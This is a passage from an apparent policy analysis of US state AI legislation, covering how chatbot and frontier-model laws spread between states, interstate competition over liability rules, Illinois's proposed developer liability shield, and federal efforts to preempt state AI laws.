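The chatbot laws can be grouped by source. Rhode Island's law closely resembles New York's from 2025. Both require a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, and set a penalty of up to $15,000 a day. Oregon's law, like California's, offers a choice between actual damages and $1,000 per violation. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska all regulate a "conversational AI service" and limit monetary liability to $500,000 per operator.

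In these groups, states also copied dollar amounts, which qualifies the earlier finding that they mostly borrow definitions. Because Orrick wrote all the summaries, they may make the duties sound more alike than the statutes do, but one firm's writing habits cannot explain a matching cap of $500,000. States can still copy one part of a law without the others. Colorado used the same term for the services it covers as Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska did, but it enforces the rules through its own consumer protection act.

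The order in which states adopt laws doesn't always show who copied whom. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) says Idaho's law "closely follows Nebraska's model", but Idaho's legislature passed its bill in early April, before Nebraska enacted its own on 14 April. Either Idaho's sponsors worked from Nebraska's bill while it was still pending, or both states worked from a draft that someone else supplied.

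Idaho also borders Oregon, which had acted a few weeks earlier, but did not obviously borrow from it. That fits DellaVigna and Kim's finding that states now follow states controlled by the same party more than they follow their neighbours. Remedies divide less clearly by party, since Republican-led New Hampshire and Tennessee let individuals sue and Democratic-led New York does not.

The templates differ most in how they define a chatbot. The Future of Privacy Forum distinguishes definitions based on what a system can do (California), how it behaves (New York in 2025), and what its maker intended (the GUARD Act, a federal proposal). California's definition would cover a homework tutor that remembers each student if the tutor were capable of meeting a student's social needs and keeping up a relationship. Under New York's, coverage would depend on whether the tutor did things like bring up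 the student's feelings unprompted. The GUARD Act would cover it only if the company had designed or marketed it for companionship. Idaho and Nebraska would cover it if it was open to the public and mainly simulated human conversation, on any subject.

New York has since replaced its own 2025 definition with a much broader one. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a blog post that quotes the bill, S 9051B covers generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" to users. A customer-service bot is exempt only if it cannot discuss anything else. Rhode Island's law, which resembles New York's 2025 version, takes effect on the same day as the replacement.

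### Adam's Law

California has also changed its chatbot law. On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, which legislators named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. SB 243 had required operators who knew that a user was a minor to say that the chatbot was AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable steps against sexual content. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the new law repeals those three rules and replaces them with a much longer list. Oregon's SB 1546 contains rules for minors very similar to the three in SB 243, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Adam's Law.

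Under Adam's Law, an operator must either determine every user's age or treat every user as a child. From July 2027, an operator that admits children must assess the risks before releasing a new chatbot, publish a child safety policy, and switch off features such as long-term memory by default. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents, but omits the crisis-line option.

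In 2025, child-safety groups including Common Sense Media first supported California's SB 243. They withdrew their support after amendments that they thought conceded too much to the industry, and backed a stricter bill, AB 1064, instead, as CalMatters (2025) reported. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, eventually came to support SB 243. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, so the California law that other states could copy in early 2026 was the one the industry had accepted.

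Supporters of AB 1064 then turned it into a ballot initiative, the Kids AI Safety Act, which Engine expected in mid-2026 to qualify for the November ballot. It is unclear what happened to it after that. The threat of the initiative may well have helped SB 1119 through the legislature, since companies usually prefer a statute they can negotiate to a measure they cannot amend. OpenAI supported the bill, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", according to Lecher.

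### Why the frontier laws stayed closer

Frontier-model laws resemble each other more than chatbot laws do, probably mainly because they cover fewer companies. Only a handful have both a model above the computing threshold and $500 million in revenue. As bills moved from California to New York to Illinois, the same few legal teams could ask each legislature for the text they already had to obey. Chatbot laws cover tutoring services, game makers, retailers and anyone else who puts a chatbot on a website. Many of them want an exemption, and each exemption is another way two bills can differ.

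The frontier bills also have provisions in common. Their computing threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report on models above $10^{26}$ operations. This suggests a common source more than copying between states. The $500 million revenue threshold is strong evidence of copying, because it appeared in California's SB 53 and then in New York's amended act and Illinois's bill, and New York made its amendments after California had acted.

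The frontier laws also came one at a time, so New York could amend its act to match a finished statute and Illinois could start from two. Legislators in 34 states, however, were drafting chatbot bills in the same few months, when the two most prominent statutes, California's and New York's, defined the chatbots they covered differently.

The two kinds of law also differ in their remedies. Frontier-model laws require companies to provide documents and let the state fine them, which needs little adjustment to local law. Chatbot laws respond to lawsuits by grieving families, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that their provisions closely track the complaints in cases such as *Garcia*. Legislators had to decide whether to let such families sue. Several avoided the question by declaring a violation an unfair trade practice, but each state's unfair-practices statute has its own rules about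 who may sue and for what, so the same wording can create different rights in different states.

Industry support does not fully explain why some of these laws are more uniform than others. OpenAI had opposed earlier frontier bills but endorsed SB 315, calling it a way for a few large states to set a national standard. This surely helped in Illinois, where legislators were also considering a bill to shield AI developers from liability. But OpenAI also supported Adam's Law, and the trade group supported SB 243, yet the chatbot laws still varied. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) records that Illinois enacted SB 315 in the same session in which a companion chatbot bill, SB 3262, failed.

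Three laws are a small sample. Democrats controlled all three state governments, so it is unclear whether a Republican-controlled state would adopt the same text.

### Who carries the bills

Organisations that want states to act alike usually write a model bill and take it to legislators. Public Citizen offers a model chatbot bill and help to any lawmaker who wants to introduce it. Several advocacy groups, including the Consumer Federation of America (CFA), back another model bill that would restrict what companies do with the data people type into chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported that lawmakers in Arizona and Vermont had introduced bills based on it, and that its backers were talking to lawmakers in Maryland, Kansas, Illinois, Louisiana, Oregon, Texas, South Carolina and Utah.

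Public Citizen's tracker labels six entries as taking a "data privacy approach". They come from Arizona, Kansas, Louisiana, Maryland, South Carolina and Vermont, all of which are on Bloomberg Government's list. This overlap strongly suggests that most of the six derive from the CFA model. By 23 June 2026, five had failed and Arizona's had not advanced beyond introduction. The campaign got its text into at least two legislatures, and probably six, without producing a law.

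Groups of legislators are a second channel through which bills spread. The best known in AI policy is a working group led by Connecticut Senator James Maroney and convened by the Future of Privacy Forum, with members from most states. They mainly discussed broad laws on high-risk AI, like the one that passed in Colorado and the one that did not pass in Connecticut. The group gave legislators a shared vocabulary and contacts in other states, but they still had to find the votes in their own legislatures.

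The Uniform Law Commission is the most formal channel for spreading laws between states. States appoint lawyers, judges, legislators and law professors to it to draft statutes that every state can enact in the same words. Its great success in technology law was a 1999 act on electronic signatures and records, which 49 states adopted. Its 2021 act on personal data did badly because states preferred to copy privacy laws that other states had already passed. The commission takes years to draft an act and has none on chatbots or frontier models, so it cannot have shaped either set of laws.

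The texts that spread furthest were statutes or bills that another legislature had taken seriously: SB 53, SB 243, New York's 2025 law and Nebraska's bill. A sponsor who brings one of these can tell colleagues that it survived lobbying and a governor's review somewhere else, which isn't true of an advocacy group's draft. But outside groups also help write the bills that legislatures pass. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* says that SB 243 mirrors New York's earlier proposal, but the same lobbyists may have shaped both.

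### Patchwork or consensus

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, has described "fifty states going in fifty different directions", citing some 1,200 AI bills introduced in 2026. Hayden disputes this in a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Of the 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025 that the memo covers, only 33 (12%), from 12 states, contained rules specific to developers or deployers. MultiState counted 1,136 AI bills in 2025. Of these, 136 became law, and 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies.

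Hayden is right that bills are the wrong thing to count, since companies only have to obey those that become law. The claim of consensus is weaker, because it rests on broad themes such as transparency, safety and accountability, which almost any two AI laws would share. The memo also stops at the end of 2025, so it leaves out 13 of the 18 chatbot laws in the table. Hayden opposes a federal standard only if it is so broad that it would override state protections for children and consumers.

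People who advise companies on the 2026 laws disagree about how much the chatbot laws vary. Eichen and Leong find them "more alike than they are different", because nearly all combine a notice, a crisis protocol and extra protection for minors. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls them a rapidly emerging patchwork, and Engine warns that a startup with users in a dozen states could face a dozen sets of obligations.

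A single chatbot could comply with all the state reminder rules MultiState describes by reminding minors every hour and adults every three hours. Some states require reminders every three hours for all users, others only for minors, and Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors. Eichen and Leong also expect largely the same age-check techniques to satisfy both California and Colorado, two of the stricter states.

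Finding out which rule is strictest costs money, however. MultiState lists Georgia among the states that require a reminder every three hours for all users, but Orrick's tracker lists a Georgia requirement of one every hour for minors. If two specialist trackers can differ on a number in a statute, a five-person company will need a lawyer to check it. This part of the startups' complaint is valid even if the duties are compatible.

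Tennessee is the exception. If Engine's reading is correct, the offence lies in how the model was trained, so reminders and crisis protocols would not help a company. The company would have to train a different model or defend itself in court.

The enacted laws are also similar partly because of which bills passed. By Public Citizen's classification, seven of the 2026 bills that protect minors from extreme harms had become law by 23 June and 13 had failed. Engine says that one of the seven, Tennessee's SB 1700, only commissions a study. Among bills that restrict manipulative features, such as those that encourage emotional dependence, two had become law and 26 had failed. Legislators agreed on crisis lines and on keeping sexual content away from children, but mostly could not agree on changing how the products hold people's attention. California and New York went further in the autumn, so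 the most populous states with chatbot laws are now among the furthest from the common core.

Remedies for injured users vary by state. Of the 16 states, only California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Tennessee clearly give users their own claim for personal injury. In Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii and Maine, whether users have such a claim depends on general statutes on unfair practices. Washington's general statute probably excludes these injuries.

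## Competition between states for AI companies

Companies have reason to prefer a chatbot law like New York's, which only the attorney general can enforce, so a legislature might drop injured users' right to sue in order to attract companies. But if the victims live in the state and the companies that pay them are elsewhere, a legislature can help its own voters at other people's expense by making liability stricter. Which argument applies depends mostly on whether a company can escape a rule by moving.

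### Whether moving helps

O'Hara and Ribstein (2000) argue that businesses that dislike a state's law can leave, and that lawmakers who want to keep them have to take that into account. The threat to leave is most credible when leaving is easy, as it is in company law. An American corporation can incorporate in any state, and that state's law governs how its managers and shareholders deal with each other, wherever the company does business. O'Hara and Ribstein think this pressure mostly improves the law, but they accept that it can also defeat useful rules. For example, businesses have threatened to leave states that regulated pollution on their own, and this is a common justification for federal environmental law.

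Companies have much less room to escape a state's injury law. Symeonides's *Choice of Law for Products Liability* reviews product liability cases from 1989 to 2004. When the victim had lived, bought the product and been injured in the same state, courts applied that state's law in 79% of cases. Moving its offices would therefore rarely free a company from a strict state's law.

This tempts states to shift costs to outsiders. O'Hara and Ribstein, in *Interest Groups, Contracts, and Interest Analysis*, describe a state with few manufacturers whose legislature imposes more product liability than consumers would choose to pay for, because few voters there side with the manufacturers. Judges can do the same. Richard Neely, who sat on West Virginia's highest court, wrote with unusual openness that he would continue to "redistribute wealth from out-of-state companies to injured in-state plaintiffs"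 for as long as the law let him, and that doing so helped his job security.

In 1991 West Virginia's highest court decided *Blankenship v. General Motors*, about a driver who blamed his car's design for making his injuries worse. Some courts required such plaintiffs to prove which injuries a safer design would have prevented, while others required the manufacturer to disprove the claim. According to *Product Liability and Game Theory* (Krauss 2002), the court thought the first rule more sensible but adopted the second. It reasoned that West Virginians already paid for the second rule through national car prices, so they might as well benefit from it. The court added that whenever states disagreed on an issue in such cases, it would take the side most favourable to plaintiffs. This is an example of competition between states spreading stricter liability rules.

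### Hay's argument in numbers

Krauss, a critic of modern product liability law, presents Neely's reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. In his table, each state chooses between a neutral rule and one that favours local plaintiffs over companies from elsewhere. Each cell lists State A's payoff first and State B's second. The numbers are arbitrary except for their order.

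| | B: neutral rule | B: favours local plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| A: neutral rule | 40, 40 | −10, 55 |
| A: favours local plaintiffs | 55, −10 | 5, 5 |

State A gains 15 by favouring its own plaintiffs, whatever State B does. It gets 55 instead of 40 if State B does not favour its own plaintiffs, and 5 instead of −10 if State B does. State B has the same incentive, so both states end up with 5 when they could each have had 40.

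The law professor Bruce Hay proposed a way out of the dilemma in 1992. Courts traditionally applied the law of the place of injury, so it made no difference where a company built its factory. Most states now weigh each state's interest in the case, and the place of manufacture can count. Suppose a factory is in strict State A and a customer in lenient State B is injured at home. Under the newer approach, the customer might persuade a court in B to apply A's law because the product was made there. If the company moved its factory to B, the customer could no longer make that argument. State A could therefore lose some factories because of its strict law.

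To see what this does to the dilemma, suppose that whenever one state is strict and the other neutral, factories worth 20 move from the strict state to the neutral one. Krauss's table becomes:

| | B: neutral rule | B: favours local plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| A: neutral rule | 40, 40 | 10, 35 |
| A: favours local plaintiffs | 35, 10 | 5, 5 |

State A now does better with the neutral rule whatever State B does, since 40 is more than 35 and 10 is more than 5. This holds only if the factories that move are worth more than 15. If they are worth less, both states still favour their own plaintiffs.

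Hay also suggested a test. If he was right, lenient states should have switched to the newer approach to attract manufacturers, while strict states kept the old one. According to Krauss, Hay acknowledged that the reverse had happened. Krauss suspects that judges willing to discard an old choice-of-law rule are also willing to discard old limits on liability. Symeonides's finding is another problem for Hay, because the factory's location rarely matters if courts usually apply the law of the victim's home state.

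Both tables are based on the assumption that the neutral rule is better. If a strict rule prevents injuries at low cost, a state that adopts it is not exploiting anyone, and other states would gain by copying it. Krauss has little doubt that much product liability is excessive, but nobody has the evidence to say the same about AI liability.

The dilemma also depends on companies charging the same price in every state. If a company could charge more in a strict state, that state's consumers would pay for its rule. *Personal Jurisdiction and Product Liability*, by Klerman, proposes letting people sue where they bought a product, so that manufacturers can set prices to reflect the cost of liability in that state's courts. AI companies could probably do this more easily than toolmakers, since they know roughly where their users are. But they generally charge one national price and offer many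 people free access, so people in other states would bear most of the cost of a strict state's rule.

### Tort reform since the 1980s

State legislatures have mostly moved towards weaker liability since the 1980s. *The Record* (2025), by the American Tort Reform Association (ATRA), counts 40 states that have changed their rules on joint and several liability since 1986. It also counts 24 that have changed the collateral source rule, which stops a defendant from deducting the victim's own insurance payouts from the damages. Many states are on both lists. The association campaigns for these changes and offers model legislation for each. Its count leaves out earlier laws, including those from a first wave of reform in the mid-1970s.

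The timing of the laws suggests a cause other than a race to attract business, though the pattern resembles one. The Congressional Budget Office attributes the laws to problems with the cost and availability of liability insurance. Expensive insurance across the country could lead many legislatures to act at once without any competition between them.

*What Drives Tort Reform Legislation?* is the closest thing to a test. It uses hazard models, like the diffusion studies described earlier, to explain when states adopted reforms. The strongest predictor was the amount of litigation in the state, measured by insurers' losses, the number of lawyers and the number of tort cases filed. States also acted sooner if Republicans controlled the government, if one party held both the legislature and the governorship, or if the state's Democrats were relatively conservative. The paper also found regional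 effects, but competition, imitation and a shared insurance market could each produce those.

A direct test of competition between states would need a measure of what each state stood to lose, like Shipan and Volden's comparison of a city's population with that of nearby cities without smoking limits. *Database of State Tort Law Reforms (7.1)* (Avraham 2019) already records when each common reform took effect in every state between 1980 and 2020, but researchers would still have to work out which industries could credibly have left.

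Krauss argues that most legislative reforms concerned car accidents and medical malpractice, where both sides are usually local, though he gives no figures. Doctors have to work near their patients, so they can escape a state's law by moving. In 2001 the Pennsylvania Medical Society said that 11% of the state's physicians had moved away, retired early or cut back because of insurance premiums. Krauss notes that researchers dispute claims like this. Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence about AI companies, which do not have to work near their users.

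### Awards against companies from other states

The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok tested whether courts favour local plaintiffs, as Neely described. They reasoned that the temptation would be greatest where judges run for election under a party label, because out-of-state companies cannot vote and trial lawyers pay for much of the campaigning. *Exporting Tort Awards*, their summary in Regulation, covers more than 7,000 personal injury cases. The table gives the average award, and "other states" are those that appoint their judges or elect them without party labels.

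| Corporate defendant's headquarters | States with partisan judicial elections | Other states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of state | $652,720 | $384,540 | $268,180 |
| In state | $276,320 | $207,957 | $68,363 |
| Difference | $376,400 | $176,583 | $199,817 |

Out-of-state companies paid more everywhere. That alone doesn't prove bias, because they also tend to be larger, and juries may award more against rich defendants. It is more informative that the gap was $199,817 wider where judges ran under a party label. A later study, *The Effect of Electoral Institutions on Tort Awards* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2002), still found a partisan effect after controlling for injuries, incomes, poverty and which cases go to trial.

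They also compared state judges with federal judges, who have life tenure and apply the same state law in suits between citizens of different states. Krauss reports that they found no such bias in the federal cases. Their work confirms only part of Neely's account, though Krauss treats it as confirming the account as a whole. If the bias disappears when federal judges apply the same law, it comes from how judges handle cases, not from the liability rules. The study is therefore good evidence that some courts export costs, but weak evidence that states adopt stricter rules to do so.

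Bias of this kind may matter less for AI than it did for cars. A company sued in another state's courts can usually move the case to federal court if more than $75,000 is at stake. Plaintiffs often prevent this by also suing a local retailer, as Krauss explains, but chatbots are seldom sold through one. The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco are suing a local company before judges without party labels. The table shows the lowest average awards for that combination.

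California is one of only four states whose chatbot laws clearly let users recover for personal injury. If states were using liability laws to shift the costs of AI to companies elsewhere, the strictest laws should be in states without AI developers, and California's should be among the weakest. The risk of companies relocating doesn't explain California's law either, because California had the most companies to lose. One reason so few other states have tried to shift costs may be that chatbot laws also apply to local retailers and tutoring services, which can lobby their own legislatures.

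### The shield that Illinois considered

On 4 February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444, a bill to shield the largest AI developers from some liability. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" caused by a frontier model if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report on its website.

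According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, the bill covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. It defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

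The bill would have protected developers only in the worst cases. If a careless company's model had helped someone make a toxin that killed people but did no other serious harm, the families could have sued for negligence over 99 deaths but not over 100. The bill would not have affected the suits now in court, because the harm in each is far below the threshold.

The conditions were also light. A developer could redact trade secrets from its documents and skip a new protocol for a model it did not expect to differ materially from an earlier one. It could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency test its models. The act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

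OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, testified for the bill and warned against a patchwork of state requirements. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on a company's state of mind. The Price-Anderson Act also gives the US nuclear industry special treatment, but unlike SB 3444, it created insurance pools to pay victims, which paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

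Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and to report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. According to Munis, the bill would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

The shield had few defenders by mid-April. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, though the poll deserves some caution because the group opposed the bill. Cunningham himself told Politico that sweeping liability relief was "highly unlikely" to survive in the final bill. In May, OpenAI told the state Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). Niedermeyer said that OpenAI had backed SB 3444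 because it contributed to a consistent approach to frontier safety, and had said nothing about the shield. OpenAI's public statement in April did avoid the word "liability", but the shield was the bill's central provision, so people reasonably took OpenAI's support for the bill as an endorsement of the shield.

OpenAI and Anthropic then both endorsed SB 315, the new version of SB 3261. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). SB 3444's shield did not become law. SB 315 gives victims no right to sue, so the liability for harm to children that Munis described did not become law either. Legislators considered weakening liability in one bill and strengthening it in another, but left the ordinary rules of negligence and product liability in place.

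Competition for companies explains this episode poorly. PPC Land lists five developers that the shield would probably have covered (OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta), and none has its headquarters in Illinois. The shield would have protected developers wherever they were based, so it gave them no reason to move. OpenAI argued for consistency between states, and it largely got that without the shield. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the California, New York and Illinois laws together create a national compliance standard. Illinois also adopted the independent audits that New York had dropped after industry opposition, which is difficult to reconcile with states competing to offer the weakest rules.

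### Safe harbours, sandboxes and the right to compute

Other states have considered narrower shields. California's SB 813, which did not pass in 2025, would have helped developers defend injury suits if an approved private body had certified their models. Texas's 2025 AI statute protects companies that follow NIST's risk framework from the attorney general's claims under that statute, but not from private negligence suits.

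Safe harbours can spread between states, as data breach law shows. In 2018 Ohio gave businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard a defence to tort suits over stolen data, and Utah and Iowa later passed similar laws. These laws could rely on established standards, but AI developers are still working out what adequate safety testing looks like. A safe harbour for AI is therefore more likely to protect companies that complete the paperwork without making their systems safe.

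A state can also try to attract AI companies without changing their liability to injured people. In a regulatory sandbox, officials relax particular rules while a company tests a product under supervision. Utah created one for AI in 2024, and the state can agree to reduce a participant's fines or give it time to correct a violation. The Texas statute allows tests of up to 36 months, during which the attorney general cannot pursue a participant for breaking a rule that the state has waived. Neither programme gives a company general immunity from injury suits. A sandbox is a better way to recruit companies than the Illinois shield, because a company has to apply to the state and test there to benefit. Officials can also learn about the product before they write permanent rules.

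Montana took a different approach in 2025 with its Right to Compute Act. The act requires any government restriction on the lawful private use of computing resources to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. It mainly reassures people who want to build data centres or run their own models that the state will not easily stop them. Because the act constrains regulators, it probably does not affect private negligence claims.

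### Do state rules drive AI companies away?

In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of California's frontier-model law, would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Senator Scott Wiener, its sponsor, replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, so developers could not avoid it by leaving. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill but signed SB 53 a year later, along with the chatbot law and the ban on defendants blaming an AI's autonomy. OpenAI still had its headquarters in San Francisco in late 2026, but the laws may have done harm anyway. A company may stay for its staff and investors despite the cost, and newer firms may have opened elsewhere.

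Older evidence from manufacturing also suggests that liability rules rarely make companies relocate. Krauss cites a 1983 study in which manufacturers said they could not adjust to state product liability. He also notes that New Jersey pioneered several rules that favour plaintiffs and still attracted factories. But the fear of losing business can shape a law even if no company leaves. Governor Youngkin cited investment when he vetoed Virginia's AI bill.

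Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, has tried to answer the claim with data. Nonnecke (2025), in *State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools*, compared the number of AI laws in each state with how often people there searched Google for three AI products. States with more laws tended to have more searches, with correlations of 0.42 for ChatGPT, 0.46 for Gemini and 0.45 for Claude. Nonnecke concludes that regulation does not hinder adoption and may help it.

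The correlation cannot support the second half of that conclusion. States with many technology workers may have both more searches for AI and more AI laws. If a measure of the technology workforce had a correlation of 0.65 with both searches and laws, then searches and laws would have a correlation of about 0.42 (0.65 × 0.65) even if laws had no effect on searches. Politics could also help explain the correlation. Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, found that professional legislatures under Democratic control tend to introduce more AI bills, and such states are often wealthy and urban. Heavy use of chatbots could also lead to more laws by giving legislators a reason to regulate them. Nonnecke acknowledges that technology sectors and digital infrastructure may contribute, but does not control for them.

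The sample is also small. With 50 states, a correlation of 0.42 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.63. The count combines all AI laws, so it is a poor guide to the effect of liability rules.

More importantly, searches measure what residents want to use, not where companies put their offices. A better measure would compare company openings and hiring before and after a law took effect with those in similar states that had no such law. Even that comparison could miss the main drawback of a liability rule that applies based on where the user lives. A developer that finds Oregon's rule too expensive gains little by closing an office in Portland, but it can stop offering the product to people in Oregon.

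## Federal pressure on the states

A developer that dislikes a state's rule can also ask the federal government to override it. Technology trade groups have pressed for this, and the Trump administration has taken their side. By early December 2026, however, Congress had passed no statute overriding state AI laws. The administration had issued an order and several statements, and had joined lawsuits that a company had filed.

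### What each instrument can do

A valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. Congress can say so in the statute, or a court can infer it, for example because a company cannot obey both laws. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, distinguishes preemption from a moratorium, which suspends state authority for a time and need not put a federal law in its place. It cites the Clean Air Act as a model of a federal floor because states may go beyond the federal baseline. That is true for factories, but the act is closer to a ceiling for new cars, since only California may seek permission to set its own standards, which other states may copy.

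Congress can also attach conditions to federal funding. In 1987 the Supreme Court upheld a law withholding 5% of highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Under the Court's rulings, such conditions must be clear, relate to the programme's purpose, and leave the state a real choice. A president has much less freedom, because a federal agency can generally impose only conditions that Congress has authorised.

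The Justice Department can sue a state, join a company's suit, or file a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view without making the government a party. To win, the department must show that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so the department relies mostly on constitutional arguments. One of these, that a state may not burden commerce beyond its borders, became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to a California law on the treatment of pigs, most of which live in other states.

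Agency policy statements are the weakest form of federal pressure on the states. An agency can override state law with a binding regulation if Congress gave it that power, but a policy statement only announces how the agency reads the law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld damages for a Vermont musician who had lost an arm after an injection of a drug whose label carried an inadequate warning. The Food and Drug Administration had declared that its approval of a label overrode such claims, but the Court gave that declaration no weight.

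### Two failures in Congress

In spring 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. It would have blocked civil liability rules that singled out AI but spared general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. The Raines could still have sued for negligence, but people probably could not have used a right to sue like the one in California's chatbot law until 2035. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill later that year, but gave up in December.

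The chief economist of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption, and Broadband Breakfast points out that CCIA made these assumptions itself.

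### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In it he told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, a federal broadband programme. These are the funds a state has left after paying to build networks.

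The White House promised not to use the order to target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right that an executive order binds federal agencies, not legislatures. The broadband condition could still hurt a state without a court ruling if officials withhold the money. The state could then sue, arguing that Congress funded BEAD to improve internet access and never made the money depend on AI policy.

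As of 14 June 2026, the White House had given no indication that it had withheld money from any state, ABC News reported. The Justice Department had moved in April to join xAI's suit against Colorado, which ABC News overlooked when it reported no sign that the administration had gone to court over a state AI law.

The department entered a second case in August. Minnesota's HF 1606 bars anyone who controls a website, app or program from letting users undress or sexually alter people in images with AI, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for a violation. xAI sued in July on First Amendment grounds. According to the complaint, a platform can be liable whether or not it knew what a user had made (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Minnesota thus enacted strict liability for one kind of image, though broader strict-liability bills in Rhode Island, New York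 and Illinois had not passed.

On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest arguing that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warning that heavy state rules could slow the industry. The department took no side on whether the judge should block the law. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported on 4 September that the judge had declined to block it. On 2 October a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

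Federal pressure only partly explains why Colorado and Minnesota had both lost the power to enforce an AI law, at least for a time. xAI sued first in both cases, and its free-speech claims did not depend on the executive order. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. In the Minnesota case, the department did not ask in its filing for the result that the appeals court reached.

The remaining federal steps had no direct effect on any state. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about AI. Under the proposed statement, a law like Colorado's 2024 act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".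 Colorado had repealed that act seven weeks earlier (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

The FTC's theory grew out of the executive order. The FTC enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, and under its theory a state that forced a developer to make truthful output less accurate would be requiring deception. Even if courts accepted this, it would have little effect on injury suits. The Raines do not allege that ChatGPT was too truthful, and a safeguard that directs a suicidal teenager to a crisis line does not deceive him. EPIC told the FTC in July that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. The FTC's statement was still a proposal in late November, and after *Wyeth* a court would have little reason to defer to it.

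### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

Only a statute could do what the industry wants. The most detailed attempt was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft released on 4 June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. For three years it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on a model's use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office listed California's law on disclosing training data among the laws the bill would displace, and said that the laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Tennessee's chatbot law would probably have been overridden too, because it makes training certain models a felony.

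Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the draft turned the minimum standards set by existing state laws into a federal maximum. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its broad preemption made it harmful on balance.

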